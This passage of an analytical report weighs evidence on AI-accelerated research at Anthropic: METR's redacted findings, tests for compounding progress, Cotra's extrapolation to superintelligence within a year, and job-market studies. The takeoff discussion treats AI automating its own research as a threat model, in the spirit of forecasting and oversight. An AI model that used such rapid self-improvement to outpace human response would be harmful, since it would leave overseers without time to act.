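Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's consent. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

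Anthropic says the redacted information could help other AI developers go faster. This is a serious argument, because details of a successful training method could speed up the whole industry and leave less time for safety work. But the same details are commercially valuable, so Anthropic would have a reason to withhold them even if it didn't care about safety. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason influenced a particular redaction.

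Brinsa objects that the public sees too little and sees it too late. If a model helps build its successor, any delay in disclosure also leaves people outside the company less time to respond. For example, readers of the August report learned only in November that the private estimate had been almost 2.

Britain's parliament is now trying to obtain the full assessment. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's findings. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR but could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026). White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

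Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepts that there is a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argues that this doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that has to judge the risks. Anthropic's stated reason is much weaker against this request, since competitors would learn nothing unless someone leaked the document. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz supports the idea.

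Another option is to let more evaluators see the evidence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would embed evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic has already begun working with some voluntarily. A second team could study the same records and estimate the acceleration and AI's share of it before seeing METR's figures. If the two teams reached similar estimates, the public would have more reason to trust the result without seeing the details. The companies could also publish ratios, such as how much faster algorithmic efficiency is growing than it was in 2024. These ratios would reveal much less about the companies' methods than the underlying measurements would.

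## How can compounding acceleration be told from a one-off jump?

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled compares the average rates of two periods. A company whose models now improve at a steady, faster rate could produce that result, as could one whose rate is still climbing. The two cases diverge after the jump, but the difference is very small for about a year.

### Two paths after the same jump

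Suppose a company's progress has just sped up, and its capability index gains 12 points in the next six months. If the speed-up was a one-off jump, the index keeps gaining 12 points every six months. If progress compounds, each 12-point gain might take 80% as long as the one before: 6 months, then 4.8, then 3.8.

| Months since the jump | Points gained, one-off jump | Points gained, compounding | Gap |
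|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 9 | 18 | 19.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 24 | 27.8 | 3.8 |
| 15 | 30 | 37.4 | 7.4 |
| 18 | 36 | 49.4 | 13.4 |
| 24 | 48 | 86.8 | 38.8 |

Measurement error can easily hide a gap of 4 points. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, which corresponds to a standard error of about 2 points. A gain is the difference between two scores, so its standard error is about 2.8 points if the two errors are independent. In the second six months, the two paths gain 12 and 15.8 points, a difference of only 1.4 standard errors. In the third, they gain 12 and 21.7 points, a difference of 3.5 standard errors, which is hard to explain by chance.

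Testing more models helps somewhat, but a poor choice of benchmarks can still skew several scores in the same direction. Weaker compounding also takes longer to detect. If each 12-point gain took 95% as long as the one before, the gap would be about 2 points after eighteen months and 4 after two years.

METR dates the start of Anthropic's faster trend to October 2025. It published its assessment about a year later, when even the stronger form of compounding would have been hard to see. The eighteen-month mark falls in April 2027.

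### A line, a break or a curve?

Analysts usually compare three models of a capability record: a straight line (y = a + bt), a line with one break, and a steepening curve such as y = a + bt + ct², where c > 0.

The broken line and the curve will always fit past data at least as well as the straight line, because each includes the straight line as a special case. Their extra flexibility also lets them fit random noise, so analysts penalise a model for each extra parameter or test it on data that weren't used to fit it.

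In its April study, Epoch AI tested its curves on unseen data and found that two straight lines predicted only slightly better than several steepening curves. The candidates included a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a particular date. Epoch AI then left out parts of the data to see whether a different curve would predict best, and treated a curve as a serious alternative if it did so in at least 5% of these checks.

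Epoch AI mainly judged predictions over six months. That is a reasonable test of a forecasting method but a weak test for compounding, because a one-off jump and a compounding path differ so little over that period. The winning description also relied on hindsight, since it gave reasoning models their own line, which nobody would have known to do in 2023.

Hindsight is a bigger problem when the analyst searches the data for the date of a break. With twenty possible dates, progress will probably look faster after at least one of them by chance. When Ho and colleagues let their method choose the date, it raised false alarms in 14% to 54% of simulations, depending on the noise and the length of the record. On the real record, it chose a break in April 2024, after which the slope was 1.95 times as steep, just short of the factor of 2 they required for a detection. That date is five months before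 the first reasoning model came out, so either the estimate is imprecise or reasoning models weren't the only cause.

A method designed to detect one break can detect one even in a smooth curve. In the compounding example above, an analyst who put a break at nine months would find gains of 2.2 points a month before it and 3.3 after, and could report that progress had suddenly become 1.5 times as fast, although nothing unusual happened in month nine.

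To account for having searched for the break date, an analyst can simulate many records with a constant pace, find the largest break in each, and count how often it is at least as large as the one in the actual record. Fixing the date and the test in advance and then waiting for new models is better still, but a company or government may not have time to wait.

### What else could cause a jump?

Several ordinary causes can make a capability index rise suddenly, and each leaves different traces:

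| Cause | Observation that would test it |
|---|---|
| A larger training run | How much the same increase in computation added under older methods, and whether gains shrink when computation returns to its usual growth |
| A new training method | Whether progress slows once companies have scaled the method up |
| Heavier spending on inference, the computation a model uses to answer | Whether the jump remains when old and new models have the same budget for each task |
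| Tuning to benchmarks | Whether the jump appears on new tasks that no company has trained for |
| Catching up with competitors | Whether the model is also ahead of the industry's trend |

A new training method can speed up progress for years before it becomes hard to expand further. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* makes this argument about reinforcement learning, predicting that the recent fast growth of time horizons will slow once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of computation. A company that spends 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning can expand it tenfold by raising the whole budget by 9%, but a company that already spends half would need 5.5 times the budget.

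A model can score higher on the index without any improvement in its training if it gains a more expensive inference setting, because Anthropic uses each model's highest score across its settings for thinking and effort. The higher score reflects real ability, but a company can't keep multiplying its spending on every answer.

A series of one-off improvements can also look like compounding. A larger training run in spring, a new method in summer and more inference compute in autumn would give a steepening curve. Whether this counts as compounding depends on how much AI helped produce each improvement, which the curve can't show.

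### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The new model scored about 5.8 points above the previous trend on the company's own index. That trend had risen by 13.6 points a year, so the model arrived about five months early.

To test for a change of slope, Anthropic fitted two straight lines, trying the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one. The highest figure comes from a break at Opus 4.6, which leaves Mythos Preview as the only later model, so that figure depends on one uncertain score.

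Anthropic also refitted the index for each earlier release, using only the data available at the time, to check whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. Anthropic's greatest concern was the choice of benchmarks. Most were too easy for Mythos Preview, and a different reasonable selection could have changed the score noticeably.

In May, the writer Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the same chart showed about six months of progress in two months. He considered four explanations: chance or catching up, an unusually large training run, general skills at long tasks that would keep producing gains, and AI speeding up research. Todd found the first two most plausible but did not rule out the others.

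Some evidence supported the idea that Anthropic was catching up with the industry. When outsiders converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale, Mythos Preview landed on the industry's trend. Todd thought the two indices might contain different kinds of tasks, but a reader replied that both charts used Anthropic's data. If the reader is right, the model looked exceptional only in comparison with Anthropic's earlier models.

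Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times as large. If its training computation also grew fivefold, the average scaling estimate from Ho and colleagues would imply a gain of 6.4 points. Two months of normal growth in computation would have produced about one of those points anyway. The other 5.4 are close to the 5.8 that need explaining, although the two indices have slightly different scales and the size of the training run is a guess. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that the run used about 10^27 operations, which would be roughly on the industry's long-run trend, but it could still have been an unusually large step for Anthropic.

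AI's help seems too small to explain the jump. By Greenblatt's formula, tripling the pace of overall progress requires a researcher uplift of about 12. In February, the median respondent in Anthropic's staff survey reported an uplift of 2 from Opus 4.6, and Todd suspected even this was too high. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and concluded that human research was responsible, but it kept the details secret. Human discoveries and a larger training run could both have contributed.

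The evidence from later models is mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement and was only about 1 point above the old trend, within the margin of error. This fits the explanation that model size caused the jump, because Opus models are in a smaller class. It provides little evidence about whether Mythos Preview sped up research, since Opus 4.7 was probably almost finished before Mythos Preview could help.

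In June Anthropic described the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5 as on the expected trend line. Claude Opus 5 followed in July with similar abilities. In September, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the new models' score was right on the trend that had begun with Mythos Preview. Later models should have fallen below that trend if the jump had raised only the level of capability and left the pace of improvement unchanged, and risen above it if progress had been compounding strongly.

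Estimates of the change in slope also stayed about the same. Anthropic's lowest estimate in April was a ratio of 1.86, with the break at Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The later estimates that Mowshowitz compares were about 1.7 and 1.9. This slightly favours a steady faster rate over compounding. In the compounding example, average progress over the first year is 16% faster than in the first six months. The same increase would have raised Anthropic's ratio from 1.86 to about 2.15, which is well inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

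Todd had also suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases beat the trend on the public index. Claude Fable 5 set the next record in June, and it was on trend. But one or two releases can be misleading. In Epoch AI's scores, the record rose by 24 points a year between GPT-5.4 Pro in March and GPT-5.5 Pro in April, then by 6 points a year between GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5. From March to June, the rate was 15 points a year, the same as the average since GPT-5.

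### Signs that would favour compounding

A January 2026 post, *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, lists observations that would make its author expect software progress to accelerate without more hardware. It also judges how strong each would be:

| Observation | Strength |
|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating after the supply of chips nears its limit | Strong |
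| A randomised trial, or another study that separates labour from computation, finds compounding gains | Strong |
| Academics and others with little computing power keep making large contributions | Strong evidence that research needs little computation |
| Methods from small experiments work in large training runs | Strong evidence that research needs little computation |
| Companies with less computation keep up with rivals through talent | Medium |
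| Coding agents give researchers a large uplift | Weaker |
| Algorithmic progress shows little slowdown over the next few years | Fairly weak evidence about how hard later ideas will be |

The author ranks coding uplift low because choosing good research directions is likely to be the main constraint once AI has automated coding. Much of the evidence from inside AI companies is therefore less informative than it looks.

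The most direct sign of compounding is that the time between successive gains shrinks while computation for both experiments and final training runs keeps growing at the same rate. A chip shortage makes that steady growth easier to check but doesn't guarantee it, because a company can move machines from customers to researchers. Two shorter intervals in a row would be much better evidence than one, since a single large training run can shorten one interval and lengthen the next.

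Researcher uplift should also rise with each new model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project argue in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI's boost to software research must recently have been growing by a larger factor with each index point. If that continues, even a steady rise in the index would speed up research more and more. They calculate from METR's figures that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast in November, and one version of their model assumes 1.2 times in May. But the May figure was an outside estimate from before METR saw Anthropic's records. If it was too low, part of the apparent growth comes from correcting that estimate. Asking the same staff the same question about each new model would avoid this problem.

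Finally, equal proportional increases in uplift should keep producing similar increases in software progress. If labour's exponent is 0.5, tripling the uplift should make software research about 1.7 times as fast. If the next two triplings multiply its speed by only 1.4 and then 1.2, either something other than labour is holding research back, or ideas are getting harder to find faster than AI can compensate. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but its analysis isn't public.

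The absence of these signs would be less conclusive. In a reply to the January post, one commenter argues that a takeoff may depend on an ability that people can't expand and AI eventually can, such as learning from far fewer experiments. If so, today's research couldn't be used to predict how fast progress would be once AI gained that ability, and a model's failure to set off a takeoff would show only that the model wasn't capable enough. The post's author replies that early AI researchers will probably resemble a large human workforce, so poor returns at that stage would still make a takeoff less likely. This reply is persuasive for the next year or two, when people will still direct much of the work, but less so for systems that do research in ways people never could.

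### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence

*Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Cotra's calculation of what would follow if the acceleration at Anthropic compounded smoothly. About a year's worth of AI progress took AI from speeding up research modestly to roughly doubling the pace of progress. At twice the pace, the next year's worth takes six months, and if it has the same effect, the pace doubles again. The following doublings take three months and then six weeks. The series adds up to twelve months, after which capabilities would in theory be infinite.

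Cotra calls this a naive extrapolation and expects progress to reach a ceiling on software efficiency first. But Cotra thinks the ceiling is very far above current systems, so the process could still produce extreme superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. The arithmetic is slightly conservative because it holds the pace constant during each step. If the pace rose smoothly instead, the series would finish in under nine months.

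The crucial assumption is that each doubling of the pace needs the same amount of progress as the last. Later doublings might need more, because ideas get harder to find or because AI has already taken over the easiest tasks. Suppose the next doubling still takes six months, but the amount of progress required then grows each time:

| Progress needed for each doubling of the pace | Time for successive doublings | Result |
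|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last | 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months | Infinite capabilities within 12 months, in theory |
| 1.5 times as much | 6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.5 months | Infinite capabilities within 24 months, in theory |
| Twice as much | 6, 6, 6 and 6 months | The pace doubles every six months |
| Three times as much | 6, 9, 13.5 and 20 months | The pace keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer |

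Progress accelerates in all four cases, but the third and fourth would give people much more time to respond than the first. One doubling isn't enough to tell the cases apart, because it doesn't show how much progress the next doubling will need.

The required uplifts suggest that later doublings will be harder. Suppose software supplied two thirds of past progress, labour's exponent is 0.5 and computation grows as before. Doubling the original pace then takes an uplift of about 6, quadrupling it takes about 30, and reaching eight times takes about 132, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Uplift therefore has to rise almost fivefold in the first six months of Cotra's extrapolation and more than fourfold in the next three. In Anthropic's own staff polls, the typical answer rose from 2 in February to about 12 by November, or by a factor of 3.3 every six months. The polls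 differed in whom they surveyed and how, but even at face value they show slower growth than the extrapolation needs.

Long training runs and scarce computation for experiments could also slow the acceleration, especially once the pace is projected to double every six weeks. None of these limits has visibly slowed it yet, and Cotra's calculation is a fair account of what happens if none does.

Some forecasts give almost as short a timeline without compounding as with it. Lifland and colleagues estimate when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They expect this by the end of 2027 if progress continues at its recent rate and never speeds up again. Their full model, which includes the feedback from automation, gives a median of February 2027 when adjusted to match METR's estimate. Part of the difference comes from a more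 optimistic view of AI's current research judgement. The full model also deserves some caution, because in August even its most aggressive version gave the acceleration that METR reported in November less than a 4% chance.

Häggström reports that Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, puts the probability of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. That is very high for such an event, but it also means Shlegeris thinks the smooth extrapolation will probably not hold, at least on that schedule.

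Anthropic could check Cotra's extrapolation fairly soon. It implies that the company's models should be improving at about four times their original pace by May 2027. The company's index rose by about 15 points a year before the acceleration, so it should then be gaining about 5 points a month, compared with about 2.4 if the current rate continues. Over three months the two paths would differ by almost 8 points, which is more than the usual error in comparing two models. Outsiders could make the same check only if Anthropic published scores for its unreleased models.

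## Do lost jobs and weak hiring point to AI or to a downturn?

People outside the AI companies can't see unreleased models, but they can see monthly job statistics. Programmers are among the heaviest users of AI at work, so a fall in their employment looks like a sign that AI has started doing their jobs. Similarly, if a laboratory gets the same results with fewer researchers, AI may be doing the work the others used to do.

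But employers also cut these jobs for other reasons. The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and summer 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026), and higher rates make it more expensive to fund projects that take years to bring in money. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) lists two more possible causes. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and their advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022 before falling sharply. US tax law also changed in 2022, making companies deduct the cost of research, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of all at once. ChatGPT came out that November. A fall in programming jobs that starts around then could therefore have at least four causes, and a recession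 would produce a similar fall.

Employers' explanations for layoffs don't settle the question. A review from the think tank Brookings points out that a chief executive would rather credit AI for layoffs than admit to having hired too many people. Some layoffs also seem to free up cash to invest in AI, according to *What is really happening to jobs*, a 2026 brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. AI is a cause of those layoffs even if it takes over none of the work.

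### The "Canaries" study

One way to separate the effects of AI from those of a downturn is to compare jobs that AI could affect a lot with jobs it could affect only a little. A recession that hit both groups equally would leave no gap between them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) makes this comparison using payroll records from ADP. The August 2026 version covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The study ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, then divides them into five groups.

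Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The study finds no sign of economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large change for them barely affects the total. The gap for young workers came from reduced hiring, not more frequent dismissals. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was no smaller where exposure to AI is high than where it is low.

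The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use Claude to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to help them work. The fall is also steepest in the states that use Claude most, where young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations dropped by about 19%. AI explains these patterns better than interest rates do, but states that adopt AI early may differ in other ways. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

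### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

If jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before useful AI tools arrived, something else must have started the decline. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), of Google's economics team, consider the implausible timeline the main weakness of the AI explanation. They attribute the pattern mostly to the rise in interest rates.

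Frank and colleagues used monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad groups of occupations. In the groups most exposed to AI, the risk began rising in early 2022, then levelled off after ChatGPT's launch. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, became publicly available in June 2022, but it can hardly explain a similar rise among office administrators and architects.

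Workers in occupations exposed to AI normally have a much lower risk of unemployment than other workers. This advantage shrank as interest rates rose. In Frank and colleagues' statistical model, AI exposure appeared to have a large effect on unemployment risk after November 2022, but the effect disappeared when they included interest rates.

New graduates often can't claim unemployment benefits, so Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT came out, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already entering the jobs most exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes. They were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, which suggests the market for graduates was weak overall.

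Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that the trends diverged before ChatGPT, but argue that the end of a boom can't explain the whole fall. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom, and the reversal was roughly complete by November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment well below its 2018–2019 level, and the decline continued even after interest rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

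They also found that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. Accounting for this sensitivity lowers their estimate of the gap between the most and least exposed fifths only slightly, from 17.9 to 17.8 points. This check is weaker than it looks because its measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries.

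Frank and colleagues reply that the gap widened gradually instead of opening suddenly at ChatGPT's launch, which fits an earlier cause. They also note that it shrinks after adjusting for education, from about 18 points to 9 when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that education may be the route by which AI affects jobs, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge taught in formal education. They also find a gap in occupations with few graduates.

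Both studies may be right, but about different years. Interest rates and the end of the hiring boom explain the decline in 2022 well, but explain its continuation into 2026 less convincingly. Frank and colleagues' unemployment data end in October 2025 and their data on job starts end in December 2024, so the data cover little of the period in which coding agents became powerful.

ChatGPT's launch is also a poor dividing line between the periods before and after AI. AI tools improved gradually, and an employer who expects AI to do junior work soon might stop hiring juniors before it can. Frank and colleagues cite a randomised experiment that gives some evidence against the idea that employers act early. Employers who saw evidence of what AI can do came to expect more automation but didn't change their hiring plans.

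### Comparing jobs within the same firm

Young programmers may be more likely than other young people to work at firms that are in trouble. Analysts can allow for this by comparing different jobs at the same firm on the same date. Suppose a firm with 100 young programmers and 100 young warehouse workers loses a large customer. If it keeps 80 of each, the comparison shows no gap. If it keeps 80 warehouse workers but only 60 programmers, it has 25% fewer programmers than warehouse workers, a gap that the lost customer alone doesn't explain.

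In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (February 2026) made this comparison and found that the decline for exposed young workers became notable only in 2024. They concluded that other factors had caused at least part of the earlier decline. The later date makes AI a more plausible cause of the rest, because by 2024 far more firms were using AI and the models were much better. The within-firm decline had grown to about 16% by October 2025.

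The August study gives less support to that figure. Its within-firm estimates mostly point in the same direction, but their precision varies between samples, and they changed more than the simple comparison did when the researchers processed the data differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now emphasise the simple comparison.

Even a perfect within-firm comparison would not control for a cause that affects one occupation at every firm, such as the tax change, which raised the cost of employing software developers. However, the main results are similar without computer occupations or technology firms, so the tax change can't explain most of the gap.

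Public surveys don't identify firms, but analysts can make a similar comparison using industries. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board study, calculates how many coders there would be if their share of each industry's workforce had stayed constant. For example, if 40% of coders work in an industry that grows by 5% and the rest in industries that grow by 1%, coder employment should rise by 2.6%. If it rises by only 1%, something has probably reduced demand for coders in particular.

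By this method, employment of coders has grown about 3% a year more slowly since ChatGPT's launch than before it, and slower growth in their industries doesn't explain the difference. The number of coders is still rising.

### Is the whole labour market soft?

SIEPR finds that unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. These similar rises suggest a generally soft labour market. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) explains why young people would suffer most in such a market even without AI. Firms are hiring and dismissing few people, so those who already have jobs tend to keep them while newcomers struggle to find work. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

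These figures are compatible with the Canaries study, because unemployment rates for workers of all ages can hide a change that mainly affects young workers. They also exclude people who stay in education or stop looking for work. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) found that the decline comes mainly from fewer people moving directly into a job from outside the workforce. SIEPR itself thinks AI may be partly responsible for graduates' difficulties.

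A general hiring slowdown could also widen the gap between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later and would face the slowdown then. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree.

The disagreement between ADP's records and a large national survey is harder to dismiss. From 2022 to 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth in the ADP data, but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gaps are 23 and 21 points. The decline in those industries therefore seems real, but the 19% figure probably doesn't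 apply to the whole economy.

### Employment and output together

In a downturn, companies usually sell less and employ fewer people. Automation can let output grow while employment falls. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) describes this second pattern in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, which together produce over 40% of US output. Their output has kept growing, but they have been losing jobs since late 2022. An ordinary slump in demand doesn't fit this pattern, but overhiring during the pandemic could also explain it, because companies with more workers than they need can let some go without producing less.

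Automation can also increase employment. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that better tools have made software cheaper and better, and that demand has grown enough to employ more developers. If AI doubles what each programmer can produce, companies need 25% fewer programmers if demand for software grows by half, but 50% more if it triples.

| Output | Employment | Likely explanations |
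|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | A downturn |
| Rises | Falls | Automation, or companies shedding surplus staff |
| Rises | Rises | Ordinary growth, or automation that makes a product cheap enough to sell much more of it |

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises a November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The report estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. It attributes the gap to hires that employers never made, rather than to layoffs.

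The estimate depends on how fast white-collar employment would have grown after 2019 without AI. If that growth had been only about 0.7 percentage points a year below the earlier trend, no jobs would be missing. The estimate also doesn't separate AI from other causes, and the report lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible contributors.

Two comparisons in the report are more informative than the total. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, so a general recession can't explain the loss. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed across the broader economy. This difference gives some support to AI as a cause, although the industries that use AI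 widely may also have hired more heavily during the pandemic.

### Why job losses say little about the speed of research

Even if AI had caused all of these losses, they would mainly be evidence about how employers use AI, because AI's effect on jobs depends on how many firms adopt it and how they reorganise their work. In the Census Bureau survey that SIEPR cites, about 20% of firms use AI, but only 5% report any effect on employment, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses. If AI stopped improving, firms that hadn't yet adopted it could still cut hiring for years. AI research could also speed up a great deal before other employers changed their hiring.

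The Canaries data show how weak the connection between employment and AI progress can be. By July 2025, young people's employment in exposed occupations was 15% below where it would have been if it had kept pace. The gap had grown by almost half a percentage point a month for 32 months. Over the next eleven months it grew slightly more slowly, reaching 19%. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled from October 2025, but the employment gap shows no similar change.

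Most of the workers in these statistics are also not AI researchers. About 40% of the coders whom Crane and Soto studied work in computer systems design and related services, which are largely contract work. The leading AI companies employ too few researchers for national surveys to detect a change in their number.

### A test inside AI companies

A narrower test uses a company's own records to compare the number of research staff with its results per unit of computation. If staff numbers are flat or falling while results per unit of computation rise, AI is probably doing more of the research. If both fall, the company is probably cutting back.

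Results per unit of computation rarely fall, because a company keeps the methods it has already found, so it is more useful to compare the present rate of improvement with the past rate. Suppose a company with 1,000 research staff triples its software efficiency every year, then cuts the staff to 900 and leaves the computation for experiments unchanged. If efficiency still triples the next year, something has made up for the missing people, and AI is an obvious candidate. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold, the cuts have probably slowed the research.

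Ideas get harder to find over time. If research still progresses at the old rate with fewer people and no extra computation, that suggests the remaining staff are getting more help or working on unusually productive ideas.

A company could still pass this test without automating anything:

- Improvements reach a finished model months after researchers discover them, so results can hold up for a while after layoffs.
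- A company short of money may drop speculative projects and concentrate on quick gains, which raises its results now and lowers them later.
- It may adopt methods that its competitors discovered.

The company could check for the first two by following results over several generations of models. It could also record whether agents took over the tasks of the people who left.

The test doesn't help while a company is hiring, since more staff could explain faster progress without any automation. A growing company could instead compare its own teams at the same date, as the Canaries study does with jobs. It could give two teams of equal size the same extra computation but let only one hire. If the team that can't hire improves its results just as fast, and its agents have taken on much more of the work, AI is a better explanation than money. Assigning the teams at random would strengthen the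 comparison, because managers might otherwise withhold new staff from the teams already doing best.

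## Can research acceleration be seen through an economic downturn?

A downturn can hide faster AI research, and it can also cause some of the same effects on jobs. If money for computing power runs short just as AI speeds up software research, the shortage partly offsets the speedup.

### How a funding squeeze hides faster research

Suppose growth in computation and progress in software each contribute one unit of AI progress a year, and that AI's help then doubles software's contribution. The table shows total yearly progress under different funding conditions, and also in an investment boom where AI gives no extra help.

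| Situation | Computation | Software | Total | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| AI's help, normal funding | 1 | 2 | 3 | +50% |
| AI's help, growth in computation halves | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | +25% |
| AI's help, growth in computation stops | 0 | 2 | 2 | None |
| No extra help, growth in computation doubles | 2 | 1 | 3 | +50% |

If a funding squeeze halves growth in computation, doubling the rate of software progress raises the overall rate of progress by only 25%. If growth in computation stops, the same doubling leaves the overall rate unchanged. The boom produces the same overall rate as AI's help with normal funding, so the overall rate alone cannot distinguish them.

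An analyst who knows how fast computation grew can subtract its direct effect, as with the capability indices. But an indirect effect remains, because software research also needs computation for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which experiments are the only input to software progress. In this model, halving the growth of research computation eventually halves the growth of time horizons. The paper applies the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI models would then reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029.

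This is an extreme case, because in a model that ignores labour, AI researchers cannot speed anything up. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected a milder effect, because companies short of computation would put more work into algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version in which labour matters. Long-run software progress is then proportional to a weighted average of the growth rates of experimental computation and research labour. With equal weights, AI doubles software progress if it makes effective labour grow three times as fast, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Total progress is the sum of growth in computation and software progress, which was 1 + 1 = 2 before AI's help. If growth in computation then halves, software progress falls to 1.75 and total progress is 2.25, only 12.5% faster than before AI's help. If growth in computation stops, total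 progress falls to 1.5, which is 25% slower than before AI's help, even though AI still makes effective labour grow three times as fast.

A boom is also easier to misread in this version. If growth in computation doubles while labour grows as usual, the software part rises to 1.5. An analyst who correctly subtracted the direct effect of computation would still find software progressing 50% faster, and might wrongly credit AI.

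### The delay between money and computation

Less funding doesn't mean less computation straight away. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long companies need to turn money into additional computing power:

| Way to get more computation | Scale of investment | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
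| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A downturn would slow the growth of computing power before reducing the total, because existing machines would keep running. If AI companies cut their orders in November 2026, chips they had already ordered would keep arriving until about spring 2027, and data centres under construction would keep opening into 2028. Strong compounding at Anthropic should also become distinguishable from a one-off jump in spring 2027, so a downturn could start to make the evidence harder to interpret just as it becomes useful.

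A single company can lose computation much faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud providers, as Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) describe in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. If one of them can't pay, the provider can rent the machines to someone else. That company's research slows while the industry's total computation stays the same.

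Companies can also protect their largest training runs by giving them a bigger share of the machines. Epoch AI thought this could keep training computation growing fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in the total stock of machines had slowed. The largest training runs would show no slowdown during that time, but researchers would have less computation for experiments, which would slow software progress later.

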